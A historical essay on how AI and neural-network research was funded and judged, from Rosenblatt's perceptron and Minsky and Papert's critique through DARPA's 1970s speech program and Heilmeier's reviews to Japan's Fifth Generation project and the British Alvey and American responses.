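Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, announced the perceptron in 1958 with the Office of Naval Research, which paid for it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine as having a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each took signals from up to 40 sensors, and 8 output units. Each output unit multiplied its incoming signals by weights, added the results and fired if the total passed a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer, a training rule adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights could do the task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. The rule adjusted only the last set of connections, so people now call the machine a one-layer network.

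The guarantee depends on that "if". Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. It gives 1 when the weighted total is greater than *t* and 0 otherwise. The function "exclusive or" is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose the unit computes it:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *t* is at least 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, and so must 0 and 1, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
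3. Adding these, *a* + *b* > 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative.
4. But inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, which contradicts line 3.

No amount of training can fix this, but adding one unit between the inputs and the output can. The unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its signal has a weight of −2. With the weights *a* and *b* equal to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output is then right in all four cases.

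Researchers knew the limits of one-layer networks well before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" to show this weakness and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. The difficulty was training them. The training rule for a one-layer network compares each output with the right answer, but researchers couldn't say what a unit in a middle layer should have done, or which of its weights to change. Rosenblatt listed this among his unsolved problems in 1962. He was even more pessimistic about getting a perceptron to separate a figure from its background.

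### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rosenblatt's machine could solve "exclusive or", because an association unit that receives both inputs can solve it. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of a picture a single association unit must receive.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd or even (parity) only if at least one unit sees the entire picture. For telling whether a figure is all one piece (connectedness), the number of points that some unit must see grows without limit as the picture grows, and reaches many hundreds on a 100-by-100 grid. The perceptron's appeal was that it combined many small observations, but a unit that sees this much does most of the computation itself.

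They also studied perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small patch of the picture. A long figure in two separate pieces can be drawn so that a small change at its left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at its right end, but making both changes leaves them separate. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other has been made. If either change alone lifts the total over the threshold, both together must do so too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The "exclusive or" proof uses the same argument. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could test connectedness with very little memory.

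Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several trained layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem for such networks. A careful funder could have learned from the book that one-layer perceptrons had severe limits, and that two well-informed critics expected little from networks with more trained layers.

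David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review of the book. He pointed out that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and can hardly tell by eye which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Failing such tests was therefore not a flaw in a model of human perception. Perceptron researchers had also treated the one-layer machine as only a first step. This was a good defense of the perceptron as a model of perception, but Block had no training method to offer a sponsor who wanted a working machine.

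### Did the book end the funding?

According to many histories, *Perceptrons* ended neural network research in the United States, a view Minsky encouraged. He told an interviewer in 1981 that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, that it "put a stop to those", and that no other significant one appeared for ten years.

Olazaran interviewed researchers and former Navy officials in 1989, and the dates they gave him do not fit the claim that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended funding for neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several layers. By about 1965 it was moving to antennas and telephone equipment, where its one-layer learning rule worked very well. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network machine called Minos ran out in 1966. Its builders hired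 one of Minsky's former students, learned his programming language and won DARPA money for the robot Shakey. Charles Rosen, who led them, recalled that selling the project took eighteen months to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

Rosenblatt never stopped his research, but Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The Navy office typically gave $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt was not promising an application that would justify that much. Another official, Marshall Yovits, doubted that a bigger machine would have achieved anything with the electronics of the time.

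A Cornell colleague remembered it differently. In a 1971 tribute, Richard O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited the department to research with direct military relevance. The figures are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other work, which included experiments on memory in rats. Neither man blamed the book. Rosenblatt, the person most likely to answer it, died in a boating accident in July 1971.

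Minsky and Papert were also competing for the funding. Papert later admitted that they were driven partly by seeing "funding and research energy" wasted on misleading attempts to apply such networks. The Office of Naval Research had supported Minsky's own early work, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, and by the mid-1960s his laboratory was one of DARPA's main centers. He had also advised the Stanford Research Institute, and he had been attacking perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. The book came too late to cause the decline, but its arguments were already circulating and may have helped to turn sponsors away before the proofs were published. Olazaran believes they did, but he relies mostly on the testimony of people who had lost the argument, and he found little documentary evidence on the grants.

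Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States also studied neural networks in the 1970s. Most worked closer to brain science and psychology than to AI. Even Lighthill viewed such models fairly favorably, provided that their builders mastered the biological facts.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the belief that Minsky and Papert's book had disposed of all neural networks to the success of the rival symbolic approach, whose leaders by then controlled the main grants and laboratories. This explains well how people came to treat a theorem about single-layer networks as proof against all neural networks. But he goes too far when he treats the technical case against them as no stronger than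 the reply to it. Widrow, Rosen's group and Rosenblatt all tried and failed to train networks with more layers. Their failure gave sponsors a better reason for doubt than Minsky and Papert's guess about such networks.

### The return of neural networks

Back-propagation, a training method that spread in the mid-1980s, removed that reason. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so a slight change in any weight slightly changes the output. The computer measures the error at the output, then works backward through the layers, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts them all a little. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. It lacks the guarantee that Rosenblatt proved for one layer and can settle on poor weights, but it worked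 in practice. Minsky and Papert's guess had turned out to be wrong, though their theorems remained true.

DARPA responded in the summer of 1987, when Jasper Lupo of its Tactical Technology Office asked a group of advisers to define a neural network initiative. One of them, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, suggested a national study, which the laboratory ran from October 1987 to February 1988. In the foreword to the laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), Lupo gives several reasons for the study: a conference in San Diego had drawn almost 2,000 people, the armed services were starting their own projects, Europe and Japan were advertising national programs, and symbolic AI was being seriously re-examined.

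Widrow directed the study, some twenty years after he had given up on training networks with several layers. The panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman told them to keep asking what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same job. But many panel members were leading advocates of the field, and they had also been asked to write a five-year program plan. Lighthill, too, had been asked whether a field deserved money, but he was nearly the opposite kind of reviewer. The panels could improve the plan, but they were unlikely to recommend that DARPA stay out of the field.

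It led to a call for more money over the next eight years, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*. *Military Funding*, a Swarthmore College course page that draws on an essay by Tyler Folsom, puts DARPA's 1988 proposal at $390 million over that period, with seven possible uses in sonar, radar and infrared systems.

DARPA's first commitment was much smaller than the full proposal. In November 1988 the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months, a little under half the proposed yearly rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Officials would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more.

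## Tests against agreed goals: DARPA in the 1970s

The Pentagon made further funding for neural networks depend on results, an approach DARPA had tried before. In 1971 the agency began a five-year program to build computers that could understand speech. An expert group set goals in advance for how many words the machines must know, how many mistakes they could make and how much computing they could use. By the end of 1976 one system had met almost all of these goals. DARPA still let the program end and dropped the five-year follow-up its managers had planned.

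Popular histories treat this episode as part of a general American cutback. The 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists DARPA's cuts of 1973–74 and its frustration with the speech program among the field's smaller setbacks. It dates the frustration to 1971–75, before the final test. DARPA's AI budget was under several pressures in these years, most of which had little to do with how well AI worked.

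### A law about military research

On November 19, 1969, during the protests against the Vietnam War, Congress passed a defense act that included an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield. The Mansfield Amendment allowed the Defense Department to fund basic research only if it had a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function or operation. According to the National Research Council, the rule reflected public concern that the military had come to dominate American academic science. Congress had made no finding about AI, and the rule applied equally to physics and mathematics. Some of the Defense Department's basic research programs in computer science moved to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for university science.

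The amendment was nearly four years old by 1973, and Congress had repealed it within a year of passing it, according to Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*. Haigh's column in *Communications of the ACM* dates the restriction to 1973, the same year as the Lighthill report, which would make the two look like one event.

The pressure continued after the rule ended, because DARPA's officials now knew that Congress was watching. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of the agency's computing office in 1969, recalled that his submissions on AI stressed the possible impact of the work, "not the theoretical considerations". He also needed to include more development work so that he could defend the research. But he said that DARPA found extra money for the applied projects and did not cut his basic research budget. At least part of the shift toward applications in the early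 1970s was therefore either work added to the research or a new way of describing it.

Roberts also made AI spending more visible. Much of it had been part of larger projects, such as Project MAC at MIT. He set up a formal AI program with its own budget line, divided into subprograms. The Pentagon, the White House and Congress could now ask what that money was buying, and the laboratories had to supply interim reports and more tangible results. A separate budget line makes research easier to cut, though it doesn't measure the research's quality. Some members of Congress questioned the work on chess and checkers, and later the work on speech.

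### The American Study Group

After the Lighthill report came out in Britain, the Defense Department set up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included some of the leading American AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings went to George Heilmeier, then an assistant director in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, who became director of DARPA in late 1974.

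The National Research Council, drawing on Fleck's 1982 study, says the two reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics and toward research tied to military missions. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to robots, suffered most. Its robot Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision, but DARPA now wanted work that served military missions.

The reviews probably helped to move the money, but they did not start the change. DARPA's support for Shakey ended in 1972, before the Lighthill report was published and before the American panel existed. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) explains that as DARPA realized how hard it was to build a complete robot, it turned to separate problems such as understanding images, understanding speech and planning. Its 1971 speech program was part of this shift. Saul Amarel, a computer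 scientist who later ran DARPA's computing office, thought the Lighthill report had no effect in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the panel, but the panel may mostly have given Heilmeier better arguments for a change that was already under way.

### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier was a device engineer who had helped to invent the liquid crystal display. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he said that when he arrived as director the agency was spending a good deal on AI. He said some of the research was fine and some would take a very long time, but none of it was contributing to national security. The researchers expected money without submitting interesting proposals, and they weren't writing reports that let him judge their progress. One visitor told him that his job was to get them the money, not to ask questions.

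Some earlier directors had stopped reading DARPA orders, the documents a director signs to release funds. Heilmeier read every one. He also settled on a standard set of questions for proposals, which people at DARPA called the catechism:

1. What are you trying to do? (Answer without jargon.)
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
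4. If it succeeds completely, what difference will it make to national security?
5. What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
6. How long will it take, and how much will it cost?
7. What are the midterm and final exams?

He also gave the AI researchers military problems. One was to identify Morse code operators by their individual style of tapping, or "fist". Another was to automate the work of Navy specialists who picked out submarines from wavy lines on paper recordings of underwater sound. He thought university groups did reasonably well on both. In return, he said, the agency agreed to keep funding their basic research.

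Heilmeier's main argument against AI was that nobody had given him evidence that the research would be useful soon. Licklider's loose terms had never required the laboratories to provide any. Heilmeier did not claim to have a study showing that the research had failed, and he admitted that he didn't understand some of it and had brought in other people to evaluate it.

Other accounts of the period differ. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office, told the laboratories in spring 1975 that Heilmeier was pressing to redirect their research toward problems with real military validity. In a recollection quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Licklider says that Heilmeier wanted to understand AI the way he understood liquid crystals, that this was probably impossible, and that a presentation suited to a physicist might have gone better. Skinner (2012), in *Building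 the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, is kinder, and describes Heilmeier as a mediator between the Pentagon and researchers who preferred to set their own direction. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes, thought Heilmeier's questions were reasonable but reported that he applied them harshly.

### Fifteen goals for a machine that listens

One AI program, Speech Understanding Research, had a plan, a budget, and midterm and final tests before Heilmeier asked his questions, and its managers could have answered most of them.

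DARPA began its speech research against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had also chaired ALPAC. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that a computer would never understand human speech. In 1969 Pierce had written a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* criticizing the "untrustworthy engineers" who believed that flexible recognition of continuous speech was possible. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon said in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that the letter had stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories and much of it elsewhere.

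According to Newell, researchers who wanted to revive work on speech understanding persuaded Roberts to support it at a meeting of DARPA's contractors. Roberts thought the program was too big to start on his own authority, so he asked Newell to lead a study. Roberts wanted a machine that could recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone. The study group, which included Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, and he intended to continue the program for another five.

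The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). A steering committee ran the program, while DARPA's managers kept control of the money. The committee included both contractors' researchers and outsiders, whom Newell called public members. Halfway through, it visited every site, and its public members alone voted to drop a couple of the weaker projects. "We killed our friends," Newell said. He was a public member himself, although he worked at the same university as Raj Reddy, who led one of the competing groups, and he conceded that this was a little inconsistent.

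### How Harpy worked and what it scored

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy was the most successful system. Its builders combined the grammar, the vocabulary and its pronunciations in advance into one network with about 15,000 points. Any path through the network spelled out a permitted sentence as a chain of sounds. When a person spoke, the program cut the signal into short segments and compared each with stored examples of speech sounds. It followed many paths at once, kept those that matched nearly as well as the best, and dropped the rest. This method, called beam search, can discard the right sentence if its beginning matches poorly, but it limits the explosion of possibilities that Lighthill had described.

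Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had helped write the goals, reviewed the program in 1977. The table gives his comparison of Harpy with those goals.

| Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech | Yes |
| Many cooperative speakers | Five: three men and two women |
| Quiet room | Computer terminal room |
| Good microphone | Close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 training sentences each |
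| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Artificial grammar and a constrained task | Document retrieval, with an average of 33 possible next words |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million instructions per second of speech | About 28 million |

A semantic error meant that the machine misunderstood the request. Mishearing a small word did not count if the machine still got the meaning right. The document task involved questions about a collection of AI papers, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Harpy's 5% error rate came from a test of 184 sentences, so it misunderstood about nine. It needed less than a tenth of the computing allowed but was still slow on the machines of the day. A PDP-10 running 400,000 instructions a second would have spent over a minute on each second of speech.

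Newell said that Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, had also passed, but the evidence for that is thin. Its builders tested it on fewer than 25 sentences, and it misunderstood two of them. One more mistake would have put it over the 10% limit. The sentences also came from only one speaker, while the goals called for "many".

The other contractors fell well short. BBN's system, HWIM (for "Hear What I Mean"), understood 44% of its test sentences. SRI and SDC never tested the system they had planned together, and a version that SDC built alone understood 24%.

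### Why a passing grade did not settle the argument

Newell thought the goals were so specific that anyone could see which systems had failed. The National Research Council, however, says that nobody had worked out the details of testing at the start, and that controversy followed over how the committee handled the tests. As a result, some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers believed that the program had missed its goals.

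The problem, as the table shows, is that the goals set the size of the vocabulary but required only an artificial grammar and a constrained task. They did not specify how much the grammar should constrain the speaker, which can matter more than the number of words. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words, so a six-word sentence could take about 33^6, or 1.3 billion, forms. HWIM, which answered questions about travel budgets, had an average of 196 possible next words, which gives about 57 trillion forms, some 44,000 times as many. With no grammar, a vocabulary of 1,011 words would allow about 10^18.

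Each contractor had chosen its own task and tested its system on its own sentences, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether Harpy recognized speech better than the other systems or had an easier task. Both were probably partly true. There would have been much less to argue about if the 1971 report had set a figure for the number of possible next words or required every contractor to use the same recordings.

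In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier gives another reason for the disappointment. He writes that DARPA had hoped for a system a pilot could talk to, and felt cheated when it understood only words spoken in a permitted order. But the 1971 goals had asked for an artificial grammar, so if Crevier is right, officials judged Harpy by a requirement that was not in the goals. Licklider similarly said in 1988 that the project met its main objectives but never produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that meeting the objectives was not enough to save it.

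### The cancelled second stage

Even an undisputed pass on the final test might not have saved the follow-on program. The speech program was already drawing criticism for its lack of ties to military needs when Licklider wrote to the laboratories in the spring of 1975, more than a year before the test. Participants at a November 1975 workshop discussed potential military applications, which suggests that they knew of this criticism by then.

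Newell was certain that Heilmeier was responsible. He said Heilmeier had thought the speech program a boondoggle from the beginning and had tried to kill it for most of his time as director. Newell also gave a second account, which he said was a little dim in his memory. In this account, a congressional staff member who did not believe in software research had blocked a separate DARPA program on software technology, and Heilmeier kept that program alive with half or three-quarters of the money set aside for the next stage of speech research. If this is right, Heilmeier made the largest cut to save another computing program, and Harpy's error rate played no part in the decision.

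DARPA programs also lasted five years by convention. Newell had heard this over and over, although his interviewer, the historian Arthur Norberg, had never seen it written down. The convention meant that DARPA could stop funding after five years without giving a reason, so the researchers had to make a case for continuing. The steering committee wrote a proposal for the next five years, but Heilmeier was hard to persuade, and much of the money was already gone.

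The test therefore influenced the decision much less than its careful preparation would suggest. Managers who disliked the program could point to the dispute over the results, while its supporters could cite the table. In 1985 the AI researcher Mark Stefik drew the opposite lesson to Heilmeier's, that imposing short-term goals on an immature field was dangerous. The final scores did not reflect some of the program's most valuable work. Harpy's predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, James Baker's Dragon, used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of hidden states and estimates from recordings how likely each sound and each next state is. Baker and his wife Janet went on to IBM, where they built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program with a 23,000-word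 vocabulary in 1997.

### How large the cuts were

Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, told Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing. The National Research Council says that AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much" during the tighter regime that began under Roberts.

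Few budget figures are available to settle the matter. The National Research Council's table of federal AI spending begins in 1984 and does not divide the money by laboratory. The only figures for the 1970s are totals for larger units. In 1981 Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor, told Congress that DARPA's funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. Gilliam, citing Roland and Shiman, adds that it had not regained its 1970 level by 1979. Funding for the computing office, which paid for most of the AI research, reached a low in 1979 and was back up to $82 million by 1982. These totals cover much more than AI, so they show that money was tight at the agency during the decade, but not how much of the loss fell on AI.

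Inflation may explain part of the disagreement. American consumer prices rose by about 47% between 1970 and 1976, so a laboratory that received the same number of dollars each year could buy about a third less by the end of that period. Its researchers would have felt a cut that did not appear in its accounts.

The losses at particular laboratories are easier to describe than to measure:

- **SRI** lost its support for robots, and the National Research Council singles it out as a casualty of the shift.
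- **Carnegie Mellon** lost the planned speech program, which would have cost somewhat less than the first one's $3 million a year across all the contractors.
- **BBN** lost the same program. John Makhoul's chapter on speech research in *A Culture of Innovation*, a history of the company, has a section headed "Scrambling for work" just before the one on speech recognition since 1984.
- **Stanford** learned in August 1975 that its proposal asked for considerably more than the computing office had available. Headquarters was also unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, John McCarthy's specialty, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defense.

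The evidence supports a squeeze on AI research, with heavy losses in robotics and speech and less freedom at the three main universities, but not a general collapse. Moravec was repeating what he had heard, and a threat to cut a contract is weaker evidence than an actual cancellation.

DARPA relaxed its stance on AI without any new evidence about the field. Fossum did not share Heilmeier's pessimism about AI, and he wanted Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the internet, to run the computing office. Kahn would take the job only if the agency spent more on basic computing research.

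### Tests that everyone agreed on first

In 1984 DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition as part of its Strategic Computing Program. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the methods and criteria for testing. The National Research Council attributes the change directly to the fight over the 1976 results.

DARPA ran the new evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The first widely used task, in the late 1980s, consisted of questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Every group received the same training recordings and was tested on the same new ones. The organizers supplied a standard grammar that allowed about 60 possible next words on average, a number the 1971 goals had left open. Groups could also report results without a grammar.

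The scoring was simpler as well. An evaluator lined up the system's output with a correct transcript and counted the words it had replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) and wrongly added (*I*). Dividing the total by the number of words in the transcript (*N*) gives the word error rate:

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If the speaker says "show all ships in port" and the computer produces "show old ships port", it has replaced one of the five words and dropped another, so its error rate is 40%. The figure doesn't measure whether the computer would have given a useful answer, but two rival groups scoring the same output will get the same number.

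The evaluations took place every year and included groups that DARPA did not fund, such as AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. The most successful techniques spread quickly to all the participants and then into products. DARPA kept funding speech recognition into the late 1990s. The tests probably helped sustain this funding, because managers could show steady progress on a scale that nobody disputed, but the agency also had far more money for AI in the mid-1980s than in 1976.

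Critics objected that when every group had to report a score each year, it was hard to defend a method that would do worse for several years before it did better. Groups also tended to converge on whatever had won the previous evaluation. The National Research Council accepts that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches. Some critics took them as a sign that DARPA had permanently moved away from basic research.

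## A rival's plans: Japan's Fifth Generation project

DARPA's new speech tests were part of a much larger program the agency announced in 1983. That program was partly a response to Japan's plan, published in 1981, to build computers that could reason. Britain and the European Community also approved large computing programs in 1983 and 1984, which many people described as responses to Japan too. When these governments committed their money, Japan had a plan, a budget and a new institute, but almost no results that anyone could test.

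### What Japan announced

In 1979 MITI, the ministry behind Japan's earlier computer projects, began a three-year study of what kind of computer should come next. More than a hundred people took part. They considered goals such as supercomputers for science and better workstations, and settled on computers that would reason from stored knowledge. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders. Furukawa wrote that Japanese computers had caught up with the best foreign ones, and that officials now wanted national projects to contribute original science. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro had noted a similar motive in the early 1980s. He recalled in *Report* (Shapiro, 1992) that the project was meant to raise Japan's prestige and refute the charge that the country only exploited imported knowledge.

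The name came from the practice of grouping computers into generations by their parts. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, and later ones chips with more and more circuits on them. The fifth would instead differ in how it worked. MITI presented the plan to foreign guests at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and in 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out. ICOT's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty engineers, all under 35, from Japanese computer companies for three years at a time.

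ICOT built its research on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules instead of listing steps for the machine to follow. The best-known language of this kind, Prolog, came from Europe. This program has three lines:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Ann is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cal. The third is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The capital letters are blanks that the computer fills in. Suppose a user asks whose grandparent Ann is, by typing `grandparent(ann, Who)`. The computer then takes these steps:

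1. It matches the question to the rule and fills in X as Ann.
2. It looks for a child of Ann, finds Ben in the first line and fills in Y.
3. It looks for a child of Ben, finds Cal in the second line and gives Cal as the answer.

That makes three logical inferences, and ICOT measured its machines by how many inferences they could make per second. The goal was a prototype with about a thousand processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. At the lower speed, it could answer the question about Ann about 33 million times per second. Logic programs also seemed well suited to running on many processors at once. If Ann had a thousand children, each processor could look for the children of one of them.

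The ten-year plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for parts of the system and three for the complete prototype. More processors alone could not overcome the combinatorial explosion in the number of possibilities to search, so the plan depended on stored knowledge to keep the searches short.

### How Britain answered

*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) reconstructs the British decision from interviews with sixty-one people, including many of the officials, industrialists and academics who took part. MITI had invited the Department of Industry to send observers to the Tokyo conference. The six who went included Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. They came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about creating a new kind of computing.

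By then several people in Britain were already looking for money. In September 1981, a month before the conference, the Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut its spending on microelectronics research by 25% over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas, who worked at one of its laboratories, decided that the best way to stop the cut was to propose a large national program that would need more money. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh unit had broken up after the Lighthill report, and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College were also lobbying the council that year for a special program in intelligent knowledge-based systems, the new name for AI. Kowalski had helped to invent logic programming, so Japan's choice of that method helped his case.

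The council would accept more spending only if the money came from the board that divided the science budget, and a request to that board would need to look like a national initiative. The Tokyo conference gave Clarke and his colleagues a reason to propose one. In January 1982 they met for a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford, with all six members of the Tokyo mission. The workshop recommended spending £250 million over five years, with knowledge-based systems as the single focus. Later that month Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, opened a private briefing for the heads of British computer and electronics companies, who asked for a committee of inquiry. John Alvey of British Telecom agreed to lead it.

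British official papers of the time named Japan. The Alvey committee's October 1982 report called the Japanese program "the catalyst" for the committee's formation. That July, John Butcher, a junior industry minister, had told Parliament that the term "fifth generation" was "coined in Japan" and that Britain supported the technology "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). The abstract of *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) also gives Japan's program as the reason for the committee. But when Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the government's approval in April 1983, he told the Commons that ministers had set up the committee "at the request of the IT industry".

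Both explanations are true, and the budgets show how much the industry's request mattered. The table compares the Abingdon workshop's estimates with the Alvey committee's, both from Keliher.

| Part of the program | Abingdon, January 1982 (£ million) | Alvey committee, autumn 1982 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced microchips | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
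| Knowledge-based systems research | 30 | 26 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 | 58 |
| Interfaces between people and machines | 5 | 44 |
| Communications | 8 | 19 |
| Education, management and other items | 37 | 20 |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

The Abingdon demonstrations were all of knowledge-based systems, so AI had 24% of the workshop's budget. The committee gave AI research 7%, plus whatever share of the demonstrations it could win. GEC, Plessey and Ferranti, which made chips largely for the military, supplied people to the committee or its working group. The universities had no one on the committee until its members noticed the omission at their first meeting. The industrialist who prepared the chip section said the work was largely an "editing job" on a draft that his group had already written for a European program. Japan's plan prompted the British program, but the companies that helped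 write the program had already wanted much of its content.

Margaret Thatcher's government had taken office opposed to this sort of industrial policy, and the proposal spent about eight months in Whitehall. Keliher's sources remembered little discussion of whether the Japanese machines would work. One official admitted that his colleagues could not have judged the technical details even if someone had explained them. Thatcher wanted to know whether rival British companies could do research together, as Japanese companies did, and how much of the cost they would pay. An industrialist recalled that she telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask for proof that companies would lend staff. *To every thing there is a season* (Georghiou, 2018) repeats a story that Weinstock persuaded her to back the program against her instincts. The committee wanted the government to pay about two-thirds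 of the £350 million, but the government agreed to pay £200 million.

The Treasury tested such proposals with what one source called the "Red Jelly Test". Officials replaced the name of the technology with "red jelly" and checked whether the argument still made sense. If it did, the department had not explained why that technology in particular deserved support. An argument that Britain must do something because Japan is doing it would seem to fail this test, since it works for anything Japan chooses, but Alvey apparently passed.

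### The American and European programs

In the United States, companies moved first. In early 1982 William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of computer and chip companies and proposed that they pool their research. This led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. A June 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes MCC as a response to the fear that Japan would leapfrog American industry. Because MCC's members paid for the research, the government changed course through the law, and in 1984 Congress reduced the damages that companies could face under antitrust law for joint research.

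The subtitle of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of October 1983 began "New-Generation Computing Technology", nearly the name of the Japanese institute. Over the next ten years the agency put about $1 billion into the program, for faster chips, parallel computers and AI, and for three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. According to the New York Times article, the Pentagon acted only "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had made more money for basic computing research a condition of taking the job, before anyone in Washington had heard of the Fifth Generation. In their history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman treat the Japanese plan as something that helped sell the program to Congress. This seems right, since Kahn had wanted the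 money for years and could now point to a rival.

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* added to the alarm in 1983. It predicted that the Japanese would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind without a comparable effort. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped create DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, and had visited the Japanese researchers. But he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, and any national AI program was likely to help them. The book appeared too late to influence MCC's founding or the Alvey report, though it could still have influenced Congress.

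Defense and trade were hard to separate. Miller's *Fifth Generation Supercomputers* (1985), a study of the international competition, reported almost unanimous agreement that the United States had to stay ahead in computing for national security. In 1982, government laboratories ran 25 of the country's 38 supercomputers, many of them for weapons work. Japanese companies had just begun to sell comparable machines, and federal officials had to consider for the first time whether to buy Japanese ones. MITI's supercomputer project was separate from the Fifth Generation, but Miller deliberately covered both in one paper, as much of the press was doing by then.

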